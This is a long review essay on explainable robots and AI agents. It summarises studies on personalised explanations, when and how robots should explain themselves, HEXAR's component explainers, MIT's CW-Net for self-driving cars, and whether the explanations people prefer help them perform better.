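Suppose a user is equally likely to be a technician type, who would find a sudden turn normal 90% of the time, or a visitor type, who would find it normal 20% of the time. If she finds the turn odd, the probability that she is a visitor type rises from 50% to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 89%. The robot can also withhold an explanation to learn from her reaction, but this deliberately leaves some people confused.

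In an experiment with 40 people, Soni and colleagues compared these personalised explanations with conformant ones, which are meant to work for every type at once. The personalised group finished sooner (101 seconds against 120), had fewer actions they still couldn't make sense of (0.65 against 1.45) and scored higher on a quiz about the robot (3.45 out of 4 against 2.6). All three differences were statistically significant.

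This is some of the better evidence for tailoring, because the comparison group got explanations designed for everyone rather than a weak baseline. But the researchers had assigned each participant one of five sets of mistaken beliefs, and the robot had learned about those same five. Real people won't fit these types so neatly. Participants also had to mark every action they had seen as expected or unexpected, which is a lot of feedback to ask of someone who meets a robot in a corridor.

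An agent with more data about a person may still fail to ask for details it can't infer. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave phone agents incomplete requests, such as booking the user's usual restaurant. The agents could infer some missing details, such as which restaurant, from a log of the user's past activity, but had to ask for others, such as how many people were coming that night. With more of the log, they asked fewer questions overall and fewer unnecessary ones, but they got no better at recognizing which details they had to ask for. For one model, the share of these details that it asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

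When told to clarify everything before starting, Claude Sonnet 5 asked about 85% of the details that only the user knew, up from 26%, but the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%. The test involved preferences about tasks rather than explanations, and the user was simulated. Still, a robot that plans its explanations from a long history could make the same mistake of assuming that a person's habits show what they want today.

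The methods also differ in how much they intrude on privacy. The activity log in that benchmark contained 3,051 events. A robot that remembers what it has told each person must recognise that person when they return, and *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* assumes a privacy-aware system that does this. Predicting attention, as COMPASS requires, may involve tracking people's eyes or heart rate. A visitor who only wants to know whether the robot will stop for him has little reason to agree to such tracking.

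COMPASS's pooled counts are less intrusive because they don't require a record of each person's reactions. A profile can still be sensitive, since Liu and colleagues include neurodivergence and visual impairment among the traits that might describe an audience. Asking whether someone wants spoken explanations reveals less about her than storing her diagnosis, and the answer may be all the agent needs.

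### New users, changing preferences and stereotypes

An agent has no history with a new user, and its history with a returning user may be out of date. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested how well questions and corrections address these problems. The users were language models playing people with unusual tastes, and the agents began with no knowledge of them. One type of agent could ask a question before acting, such as which drink the user wanted. Another learned only from corrections after a mistake, and a third did both. Halfway through the experiment, the users' preferences changed.

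These are the success rates on household tasks such as fetching drinks, measured without further feedback after the agents had learned the original preferences and again after they had had a chance to learn the new ones:

| Agent | Original preferences | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks first | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

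Asking first spared new users many early mistakes. But after the change, the agent that could only ask did worse than one with no memory, because it had stored confident notes about each user and no longer asked. Liang and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if an agent corrects itself after the first mistake that follows each change, its expected number of mistakes depends on the number of changes. Without corrections, its mistakes grow in proportion to the time it spends with the user.

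Corrections will probably work less well for explanations. People notice immediately if they get cola instead of tea, but they can't see what an overly short explanation left out. The simulated users also corrected every kind of mistake on request, while a real user who dislikes an explanation may just stop reading. An agent could partly compensate by occasionally offering more detail even when it seems unnecessary, or by giving old preferences less weight over time, as the forgetting curve does for old facts.

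Profiles help with new users, but they can turn into stereotypes. COMPASS's prompt describes a non-expert as having minimal technical knowledge and needing analogies, and a finance expert as caring about costs and broad risks. Such guesses can be good. In the construction case, the four domain experts rated the explanation for their profile highly and, on the whole, rated the version with their own settings lower. But four people is a very small sample, and a finance manager who used to be an engineer may find the finance profile patronising.

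Pooled feedback makes the problem harder to correct. In the demonstration, the AI expert's explanation lost paragraphs because other AI experts disliked them. Her own approval of a paragraph would have been only one response out of 91. Types based on people's reactions are safer than types based on job titles because the agent can move someone to a different type, but it still can't recognise a person who fits none of them.

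A reasonable compromise is to start from the group's average and give the individual's own reactions more weight as they accumulate. Suppose AI experts accept 38% of paragraphs, and the agent gives this figure the weight of five responses from the user. If she then accepts four of her first five paragraphs, the estimate for her becomes (0.38 × 5 + 4) / 10, or 59%. Her own reactions now count for half of the estimate, and after 20 more they would count for five sixths. A visitor who asks the robot one question and leaves gives it too little to learn from, so it has to rely on the average or offer a simple choice, such as "Do you want to hear more?"

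## When should a robot explain itself, and through what channel?

A robot can often decide whether to explain itself from the situation and what it is about to do, even when it has just met a visitor and has no record of his preferences. For example, most people will be puzzled if it stops suddenly in the middle of a corridor, but hardly anyone will be if it moves along at walking pace.

### Surprise

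*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* reports a survey on when people want an explanation and what it should contain. Thirty-three students, doctoral researchers and faculty members saw a picture of a kitchen robot and read descriptions of three to six household tasks. In each task, the robot did something likely to be unexpected. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six possible explanations.

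Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). If the regression coded the ratings as 1 to 5, the results imply that 42% of people with no surprise (a rating of 1) would want an explanation, rising to 71% at a rating of 2 and 89% at a rating of 3. Even mild surprise is therefore a good reason to explain. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people and answers from the same person tend to be similar.

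The ratings of usefulness differed a great deal:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

A *contextual factor* is a circumstance that the robot's plan depends on, such as the dishwasher being closed. The user learns nothing new from "I am going to the dishwasher", which she can see, or "I am tidying the kitchen", which she asked for. The long lists of beliefs did fairly well, probably because they included the useful fact.

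### When the robot goes to the dishwasher first

The same researchers wrote two algorithms based on these results. In their example, a user asks the robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, so she expects it to collect the cups first, but it drives to the dishwasher instead.

The first algorithm determines whether to explain. For each action a, the robot keeps a set N(a) of the actions that a user would expect next. For example, after the robot opens a door, a user would expect it to go through. If the next action is in the set, the robot gives no explanation. Otherwise it explains the action and adds it to the set, so the same sequence won't trigger an explanation again. Here the user expects the robot to drive to the table after her order, so driving to the dishwasher triggers an explanation.

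The second algorithm chooses the content. A BDI robot's plans form a hierarchy, and in this case the plan to store a used cup includes a smaller plan to open the dishwasher if needed. Each plan has *context conditions*, which are beliefs that must hold before the robot adopts it. The algorithm

1. collects the context conditions from the hierarchy (the published formula uses only the plans above the current one, but the example seems to need the current plan's conditions too);
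2. goes through the robot's next steps until it finds one that changes any of those conditions;
3. returns the conditions and the steps up to that point.

The relevant condition is that the dishwasher is closed. Driving to it doesn't change this, but opening the door does, so the algorithm stops at that step. The robot could then tell the user, "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going over to open it." The robot doesn't need to describe the rest of the job.

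Sets of expected actions are a much cruder mental model than the planning models used in model reconciliation. But looking up an action in a set takes almost no time, whereas searching for a minimal set of corrections can be very slow. The robot can also keep separate sets for different people. Someone who asked for a clean kitchen expects the robot to go there, while a housemate who didn't hear the request may wonder what it is doing.

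One weakness is that the sets record pairs of actions but not the circumstances. After explaining the dishwasher once, the robot would always go there first without explaining why, even when the door was already open and the detour made less sense. The method also assumes that the user heard the explanation and remembers it. If the sets start out empty, the robot will explain every new pair of actions, so it could explain itself very often during its first week in a home. The researchers ran the algorithms on a simulated robot but haven't tested whether people find the explanations well timed.

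### Failures and ordinary success

In a larger study, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people 16 videos of robots and asked how, if at all, the robot should communicate after each one. The videos, listed on the study's data page, *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (2024), cover more kinds of situation, seven in all: errors, inability (such as a broken wrist), suboptimal behaviour, violations of social norms, uncertainty, unforeseen circumstances and ordinary success.

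Explaining why the robot acted as it did was among the two highest-rated responses in every situation except ordinary success. Other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, were useful in far fewer situations. The researchers found no significant correlations between people's preferred responses and their individual traits, including their general attitude to robots. This is good evidence that the situation matters separately from personal taste. It doesn't rule out more specific differences between people, since a person's attitude to robots may be a poor predictor of how often she likes to be interrupted.

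*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* seems at first to contradict these findings. One hundred people watched videos or read reports of robots doing household tasks, then wrote 1,893 questions they would want the robot to answer. Of the 12 categories of questions, why-questions had the second-lowest average importance rating. The highest ratings went to questions about how the robot would handle hypothetical difficulties and how it makes sure its actions are correct. The most common questions, 21.4% of the total, were about details of how it carried out the task.

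The difference probably arises because most of these videos were laboratory and company demonstrations in which the robot did its chores successfully. People in the earlier study didn't put why-explanations near the top after a success either. A sensible policy would be for the robot to volunteer a reason when something goes wrong, and otherwise to be ready for questions about what it can do safely. Experience also affected what people asked, with novices asking more about what the robot had done and the state of the room, and experienced people asking more about difficult situations and how the robot makes decisions.

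A robot can also explain itself at different points in the same event. Nair, Rossi and Rossi, in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, recruited 85 people for a study of a robot that folded and moved clothes, sometimes with errors. Short explanations in real time scored highest for transparency, followed by detailed explanations when the robot changed its plan. The second result fits the kitchen survey, because users' expectations are most likely to be wrong when the plan changes.

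*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explaining a robot's failure afterwards from explaining it in advance. The explanations are meant to help people diagnose the problem and help the robot finish its task, and an early explanation gives them more time to do both. If the hospital robot reports at nine o'clock that beds are blocking the corridor, the ward manager can have them moved before the ten o'clock delivery. But some predicted problems never happen, and people may stop listening after a few false alarms.

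### What a body changes

A chatbot's user is usually looking at the screen when the answer appears. A robot's listener may be walking, carrying something or facing the other way, and people who never asked a question may hear the answer too. On the other hand, a robot has more ways to communicate:

| Channel | What it suits | Who receives it | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | A short reason | Everyone within earshot | Noisy rooms, sleeping patients, private matters |
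| Lights | A few simple signals | Anyone who can see the robot | People who don't know what the colours mean |
| Motion | Where the robot is going and whether it will give way | Anyone watching | Reasons that lie in the past |
| Projection onto the floor | The path ahead | People near that path | Bright light and crowded floors |
| Screen | Maps, histories and other detail | People who stop to read | People on the move |

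The best channel depends on what the robot needs to explain. An arrow on the floor would show the nurse with the wheelchair that the robot is about to turn, but not that beds are blocking the way ahead, so she needs the spoken warning. For the visitor by the lifts, the robot can answer his question about safety by slowing down early and leaving him room.

People also read meaning into robot motion that wasn't intended to communicate anything. Stange and Kopp, in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, warn that people who can't follow a robot's decisions may suspect an error or even deliberate non-cooperation. A robot that has stopped to let someone pass looks much like one that has broken down. A light could show which has happened, if people know what the signal means.

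Whether a person takes in an explanation depends on how much attention she has to spare. Bielefeld University's *Robot Nao as an attentive explainer* (2025) describes a study in which Nao, a small humanoid robot, sat beside people as they solved 20 medical tasks on a touchscreen. The participants wore eye trackers, and the system used the data to infer how well they were doing and how heavy their mental load was, then adapted Nao's explanations accordingly. A comparison group got neutral instructions that didn't adapt. André Groß, who led the study, reports that the adaptive strategy and the targeted use of negations helped especially with difficult tasks. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of reading people's gaze from the benefit of better-worded instructions. People in a hospital corridor won't be wearing eye trackers, so a delivery robot would have to rely on rougher signs, such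 as which way someone is facing.

A robot should explain itself only when it is safe to do so. If a child steps in front of it, the robot should brake first and explain afterward, because a voice or a flashing screen could draw attention away from the moving wheels. Small print on a screen may also lead people to step closer to a machine that is about to move.

A bystander, such as a hospital visitor, gave the robot no orders and probably doesn't know what it is delivering, so its goal may be news to him, though not to the user who set it. He can also overhear what the robot tells other people. "I'm taking Mrs Hall's insulin to bed four" is a good answer for a nurse, but saying it aloud in a corridor would breach Mrs Hall's privacy. The robot could say aloud that it is making a delivery and send the details to the nurse's phone.

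### Appearance and the explanations people expect

The body also affects what sort of explanation people expect. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots, with 60 people for each. A database of robots rates their human-likeness out of 100:

- HSR, a Toyota robot with a single arm and gripper, scores 9.85.
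- Nao scores 45.92.
- Nadine, which closely resembles a woman, scores 96.95.

Participants read about ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each. Kopecka and Such classed an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could think, perceive, want, feel or choose. The share of anthropomorphic explanations was 64% for HSR, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. So most explanations used mental vocabulary even for HSR, the most machine-like robot, and appearance made only a modest difference (rank correlation 0.18, p = 0.018).

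The kinds of explanation people expected were more revealing. People were more likely to expect HSR to mention sensors or scanning. The more human a robot looked, the less likely people were to expect it to cite an order the user had just given. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may feel uneasy talking to a very human-like robot or reluctant to treat it as a tool. Only four of the 1,800 explanations cited the robot's feelings, and only two cited a choice between alternatives. The last figure is surprising because much of the literature treats explanations as contrastive, although people may have had an alternative in mind without writing it down.

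These results are exploratory. The researchers tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, and used only one robot at each level of human-likeness, so something else about Nadine could explain some of the differences. They note that the explanation people expect may not be the one they would prefer or find most useful, and suggest that robots might use less anthropomorphic explanations when people overestimate what the robots can do. For example, if a human-like face leads a user to assume that the robot can see as well as she can, a plain statement of its camera's range would help correct her.

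### Finding the right reason quickly

A robot can explain itself at the right time only if it has found the reason by then, and the reason could be in any part of its software. A person who asks "Why didn't you bring it?" doesn't know whether the planner, the navigation or the speech program was responsible. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each part its own *component explainer* and adds a *selector* that chooses which explainer should answer.

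They built the system for TIAGo, a mobile robot that does jobs around the home. Its five component explainers work in different ways:

- *Planning:* a language model reads the user's request, the plan and the status of each step.
- *Navigation:* a language model reads the relevant logs, with examples of what can go wrong.
- *Asking people for help:* a causal model works out what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed.
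- *Speech:* a fixed template reports that a long utterance ran out of time.
- *Recommending pizzas:* LIME identifies the ingredient that most influenced the recommendation.

When a question comes in, the selector checks whether the last plan was invalid or any step failed. If so, it calls the explainer for the part that failed. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best matches the question. The selector also passes on context, such as which task the question is about and when the robot carried it out.

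The researchers staged 20 situations in a studio apartment, such as an obstacle in the robot's way, a person who refused to help and a robot that couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. Three versions of each task and three ways of asking about it gave 180 questions. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that had the same information, and with a version that ran all five explainers and had a language model combine the answers. Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which system had produced them.

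| | HEXAR | All five explainers | Single language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the true cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included something false | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Gave the true cause and nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.7 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

The version with all five explainers usually found the true cause but often added a false one. In the charger case, for example, it correctly identified the charger as the cause but also reported a nonexistent mistake in the plan. More information made the explanation worse because the irrelevant explainers had to produce something too.

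The speed matters for the nurse, who was four seconds from the junction. If the robot took 1.7 seconds to find the reason and 2.4 seconds to say "Beds are blocking the short corridor", it would finish just as she got there. With either of the other systems, it would still be computing the reason when she arrived.

The selector chose the right explainer 179 times out of 180, but the test was fairly easy because each situation involved only one relevant part of the software, so one explainer was always enough. If a robot got stuck because poor localisation led it into an obstacle it could otherwise have avoided, a good explanation would need to mention both the localisation error and the obstacle. Love and colleagues allow for combining several explainers but haven't tested this in HEXAR. They also produced only text explanations and didn't study how these affected users.

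### Explaining a self-driving car in real time

A self-driving car leaves even less time, and its planner is often a neural network whose internal values mean nothing to a driver. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (*Nature*, 2026), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and the car company Motional address this with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net).

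The original planner considers 146 possible paths at a time. For each one, the network computes a long list of numbers, z, that represents the path and the scene. A final layer, R, turns z into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net replaces this final layer with two new ones:

score = R′(C(z)).

C is a classifier that converts z into values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". There are eight or ten concepts, depending on the version. R′ computes the score from those values alone. The researchers trained C on labelled driving scenes and trained R′ to pick the same paths as the original planner, while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, the car drove almost exactly as well as before. The dashboard shows the concept values for the chosen path as percentages.

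Kenny and colleagues call the explanations *causally faithful* because R′ receives only the concept values. The explanations aren't necessarily accurate about the road. When CW-Net reported a concept in test data, the concept applied only 23% of the time on average. The researchers argue that such mistakes are useful to show, since a planner that confuses two situations may act wrongly in both. The labels may also leave out information that R′ uses, since a concept value, such as the one for "approaching stopped vehicle", is a number on a continuous scale.

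The team put CW-Net in a real car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel, and recorded what the driver thought when the car did something odd. The team hadn't planned these events.

At one spot the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the cause, but CW-Net's value for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place again, with very similar speeds and concept values. This shows that the driver was wrong and supports CW-Net's explanation that the planner was treating the scene as if a stopped vehicle were ahead.

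In another case, the car stopped repeatedly near a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, while the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". After the driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the value fell and the car set off. This test used a simpler version of the method, in which the classifier runs alongside the original planner and doesn't affect its decisions. The display correctly predicted the car's behaviour, but this design doesn't guarantee that it showed the planner's reason for stopping.

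The third case is the most worrying. The car always stopped for a cyclist, yet the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver eventually noticed this and began starting the tests from lower speeds. This caution was justified, because the planner wasn't set up to receive information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. Only a separate emergency system had stopped the car. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* credits CW-Net's explanations with revealing the fault, but the display showed only that something was missing. The engineers found out why in a later analysis.

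These are good demonstrations, but they involve very few drivers, so Kenny and colleagues showed recordings of the three cases online to 30 members of the public and nine Motional drivers and engineers. After seeing the explanations, 27 of the 30 and eight of the nine better understood why the car acted as it did, or were more appropriately confident. There was no control group, so some might have improved just from a second viewing.

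A further study compared showing people CW-Net's concepts with showing them the car's speed and steering. A human drove around Las Vegas with CW-Net running in the background, and the team selected six surprising clips and six ordinary ones. Ninety-nine people watched the clips with one of the two displays. After each clip, they answered questions about what the planner had registered, why the car was acting as it was and what it would do if something changed. In the surprising clips, people who saw the concepts did much better on the first two questions (by 1.29 and 1.00 standard deviations) and moderately better on the third (0.61). The third result is the most impressive, because the display more or less shows the answer to the first question.

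In the ordinary clips, the concepts made no statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. But people who saw them did worse by 0.51 standard deviations on the question of why the car was acting as it was. This difference would be significant if tested alone (p ≈ 0.01), so it deserves a follow-up. If it holds up, a display that stays off until the car does something surprising would work better than one that is always on.

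### Long deployments, real settings and several listeners

The research on timing mostly measures people's reactions to pictures, videos and short trials, but what surprises people is likely to change over months of living with a robot. A household that has seen the robot open the dishwasher first a hundred times needs no explanation, but a guest does. A software update may change the reason for an action without changing the sequence, and a robot that only checks sequences would not explain the new reason. To study these changes, researchers would have to leave robots in homes for months and record which explanations people ignore, ask for or switch off.

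Experiments also need more realistic settings. Love, Andriella and Alenyà point out in *What Would I Do If...?* that most experiments on explainable robots use controlled environments and often hand-picked explanations. They instead tested automatically generated explanations "in the wild". On public roads, CW-Net has run only while a human was driving. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that nobody has yet shown that CW-Net's information arrives early enough for people to intervene reliably. A proper test would count how often drivers took over in time when there was danger and how often the display led them to take over for no reason.

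None of these studies measured how well one robot's explanation served several listeners at once. Extending the kitchen algorithm to explain whenever anyone present would be surprised could make the robot talk a lot. If five people share a room and each independently finds a random 20% of the robot's actions surprising, about 67% of the actions will surprise at least one person (1 − 0.8⁵). The robot could ignore mild surprise, or signal to everyone with a light and speak only to the person whose next move depends on the reason for its action. It would then need to estimate who is in the room, what each person expects and who can hear.

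## Do people do better with the explanations they prefer?

Much of the evidence on what a robot should explain, and when, comes from asking people what they want. People choose settings from a menu, rate how useful an explanation would be or pick the better of two. Their answers would be an easy guide for designers if people also understood more and decided better with the explanations they liked. Sometimes they do, but several experiments have found that people did not do better with the explanations they preferred.

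### Five outcomes

"Better" can refer to at least five outcomes:

| Outcome | What it means | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The listener likes the explanation | Ratings and rankings |
| Understanding | The listener can tell what the agent is doing and why | Self-ratings, or a test such as predicting its next action |
| Trust | The listener is willing to depend on the agent | Questionnaires |
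| Correct reliance | The listener accepts good advice and rejects bad advice | How often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice |
| Task performance | The job gets done well | Scores, errors, time or length of route |

*Inappropriate compliance* means following the agent's advice when it is wrong. Suppose the hospital robot proposes ten routes and three of them are bad. A supervisor who approves all ten makes seven correct decisions, and her rate of inappropriate compliance is 100%. If she rejects all ten, the rate is zero, but she makes only three correct decisions. If she approves six of the good routes and rejects two of the bad ones, she makes eight correct decisions and the rate is 33%. So a low rate is a good sign only if she also accepts most of the good advice. Similarly, high trust is a good sign only when the agent is trustworthy.

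*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered quiz questions with AI help, counts both kinds of error. *Over-reliance* is switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and *under-reliance* is failing to adopt the AI's correct advice. When teams started with the right answer, they switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from help. A team's skill at the quiz didn't predict its skill at using the AI. Some strong teams ignored good advice, and some weak teams accepted too much bad advice.

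Few experiments measure all five outcomes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, notes that user studies typically measure task performance, whether people know when to trust the model, or people's own reports of understanding and trust. It adds that the results are often inconsistent. Some of the inconsistency may arise because the same explanation can raise one outcome without changing another.

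### When satisfaction and understanding come apart

The clearest example is *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), in which 189 Americans chose the age at which imaginary people should claim their state pension to collect the most money. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the correct answer after each. A third got no explanation, and another third got an *actionable* one, with information that could help in later cases. The rest got a *placebic* explanation, which looked like a reason but gave them no new information.

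Everyone then did ten more cases without help, for a bonus that shrank with each year their answer was off. People who had read the actionable explanations earned significantly more than either other group. Those who had read the empty ones did no better than people who had read none. Both kinds of explanation left people equally satisfied, so designers relying on ratings would have judged them equally good.

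A personalised explanation can also help people who don't especially enjoy it. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) describes a tutoring program for students who score low on conscientiousness and on the enjoyment of effortful thinking. Such students tend to skip explanations, so the personalised version showed the explanation with each hint, without changing its content. Students who used this version spent more time with the explanations, learned significantly more and felt they understood the hints better. They also tended to find the explanations more distracting and confusing, although these differences weren't significant.

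This result is some evidence that tailoring explanations to personality is worthwhile, though Nimmo and colleagues' study suggests it hardly is. The program used personality to decide how forcefully to present an explanation, whereas their study gave everyone the same kind of explanation.

In a master's thesis, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, Kap (2022) reports higher ratings but no clear gain in performance. People in a survey first ranked styles of explanation for six situations that a search-and-rescue robot might face. Then 46 other people led a simulated rescue, half with a robot that used the styles the survey favoured and half with one that chose styles at random. Leaders given the favoured styles reported significantly more trust, satisfaction and understanding. But the two groups saved about the same share of survivors (36.2% with the favoured styles against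 34.4% with random ones, p = 0.43) and scored about the same on a test of their awareness of what was happening around them (83.9 against 82.1 out of 100).

One reason may be that all the styles gave the same amount of information, so a leader given a less pleasant explanation could still make the same decision. The test was also fairly easy, since everybody scored above 60. The robot fitted its style to a role, using other people's rankings, so the experiment gives little evidence about what would happen if it learned each leader's own preferences.

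### Preferences and mistakes in a driving simulator

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that studied individual preferences and performance together. The first had 30 participants and appears to be the completed version of the 17-person driving study by Tambwekar and colleagues, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

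The task was the same. The car justified each suggested turn with a sentence, a saliency map or a decision tree, and about 30% of its suggestions were wrong. Roadblocks left one best route to the goal. A wrong suggestion always pointed the opposite way from the best turn, so a participant who noticed an irrelevant reason, such as the president's motorcade being in town, could tell that the suggestion was wrong and work out where to go.

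On average, people again preferred sentences to both other formats (p < 0.001). They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with saliency maps (p = 0.002).

Trees had one advantage. A smaller share of the mistakes people made with them came straight after another mistake. Silva and colleagues suggest that trees make it easier for people to see what went wrong and correct their understanding of the agent. But trees also took significantly longer to read than the other formats, so people may simply have been more careful.

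The researchers then grouped people by favourite format to see whether each group did best with its own favourite, and found no significant evidence that it did. The test was fairly weak. Most people probably chose sentences, leaving few who favoured trees or saliency maps, so a modest link between preference and performance could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the result gives an agent no reason to assume that a driver will make fewer mistakes with the format she likes.

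### Balancing preference and performance

The second experiment tested an agent that took both into account. At each junction, it chose one of the three formats based on whether the driver had said she would like to see more explanations of that type and whether she had taken the best turn after seeing one.

For each record, the agent counted the bad experiences with each format and scaled the count up if the format had few good ones. It then divided this number by the number of formats that had caused any bad experience to get a score, and was less likely to choose formats with higher scores. The paper's text and its printed equation scale the counts slightly differently. The researchers based the score on bad experiences because these had been rarer and more informative than good ones in pilot tests.

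This produces two sets of probabilities, P for preference and T for task performance. The agent combines them as

B = λP + (1 − λ)T,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a driver likes sentences but makes fewest mistakes with trees:

| | Sentence | Saliency map | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, P | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Performance, T | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Combined, λ = 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
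| Combined, λ = 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

With a weight of 0.8, for example, the probability of showing her a sentence is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. The agent draws the format at random from the combined probabilities, so even with a weight of 0.2 it would show her a sentence 36% of the time.

The weight, λ, depends on whether the driver seems likely to take a wrong turn. A neural network, adjusted to each driver as she plays, predicts which way she will turn. If it expects the best turn, λ is the probability it gives to that turn. If it expects a wrong turn, λ is one minus the probability of that turn. A weight of 0.8 means the network is 80% sure she will turn correctly, so the agent leans towards the format she prefers. At 0.2, the network is 80% sure she will turn wrongly, so the agent leans towards the format that has helped her most.

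This rule gives odd results when the network is unsure. If the network gives 40% to one turn and less to each of the others, λ is 0.4 when that turn is the best one and 0.6 when it is wrong. The agent therefore gives her preferences more weight when a mistake is more likely. Setting λ to the probability of the best turn in every case would avoid this.

Sixty people took part. After some practice, during which the agent gathered its first data, each person did three tasks with the balanced agent and three with one of four alternatives, in varying order. Twenty-four people compared it with an agent that used performance alone, and 12 people made each of the other comparisons. The table shows how each alternative did relative to balanced selection, with p values in brackets:

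| Alternative | Wrong advice accepted | Extra steps to the goal | "Yes, show me more of these" | Judged afterwards to suit their preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | More (0.018) | More (0.038) | More often (0.020) | No clear difference (0.117) |
| Random format | More (0.033) | No clear difference (0.153) | No clear difference (0.317) | Less (0.036) |
| Performance only | No clear difference (0.146) | No clear difference (0.314) | No clear difference (0.108) | No clear difference (0.959) |
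| Always sentences | No clear difference (0.869) | No clear difference (0.377) | No clear difference (0.206) | No clear difference (0.825) |

The preferences-only agent earned more approval at the junctions than the balanced agent, but people accepted more wrong advice from it and took longer routes. Afterwards, they didn't rate it as significantly better at suiting their preferences, and the ratings leaned towards the balanced agent. They also rated the performance-only agent, which ignored their answers, as about as accommodating as the balanced one. Silva and colleagues conclude that people in this task cared more about reaching the goal than about seeing their favourite format.

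The evidence is weaker than the list of significant results suggests. The researchers ran 20 tests on these comparisons, including tests of how long people took to decide. Five gave a p value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one, so it probably doesn't explain all five. But none of the five would survive a standard correction for 20 tests, so it is hard to be confident about any particular one.

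The experiment also doesn't show that the balancing itself helped. The balanced agent did no better than the agent that used performance alone, or than the one that always used sentences. Silva and colleagues take the second result as a sign that balanced selection will match the best single format in a new task, without a study to identify that format. This goes too far, because the experiment covered only one task and, with twelve people, could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers themselves calculated that a thorough comparison would have needed more than 240 participants.

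Some features of the set-up also limit what the results mean for a real car:

- The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and taught participants which reasons were signs of a malfunction. A real planner's mistakes don't come with a standard set of clues.
- Participants sometimes recognised bad advice and took it anyway, because it pointed towards the goal and they hoped it would be right this time. So inappropriate compliance partly measured wishful thinking, which a clearer explanation might not fix.
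- The agent needed to know the best turn in order to score the driver and set λ. A real agent with that knowledge could simply recommend the best turn.

Most participants in both experiments were university students, with average ages of about 24 and 25.

### Is any explanation better than none?

Studies so far have mostly compared one explanation with another. Two 2026 studies also included people who got no explanation, and neither found a clear benefit from getting one.

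*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports how length and trust changed when an agent gave only the reasons that separate its action from an alternative. For example, the office agent fetched its own card on the way to getting coffee in the kitchen. If someone asks why it fetched the card, the full answer has six parts: its goal of having kitchen coffee, three facts about what was available and two preferences. If someone asks why it didn't borrow a colleague's card instead, the answer needs only two parts: its own card was available, and it prefers using its own.

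The method leaves out goals that both options would serve. It also leaves out the conditions for earlier steps, because it assumes that anyone who questions this step accepted the earlier ones. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated agent programs, full explanations kept getting longer as the agent had more to consider. But once full explanations exceeded about ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length.

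People didn't consistently prefer the shorter version, as the split between scenarios described earlier showed, and those who received it didn't rate its quality any higher. But they did trust the system more than people who received the full version. These are the median trust scores out of 5:

| | Contrastive | Full | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.50 |

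Contrastive and full explanations differed significantly for both systems (p = 0.009 and p = 0.042). Neither differed significantly from no explanation.

In the two scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, and only in those, people who had been reading full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read no explanations. One possible reason is that a long list of considerations makes a simple decision look doubtful. The paper suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust and confidence.

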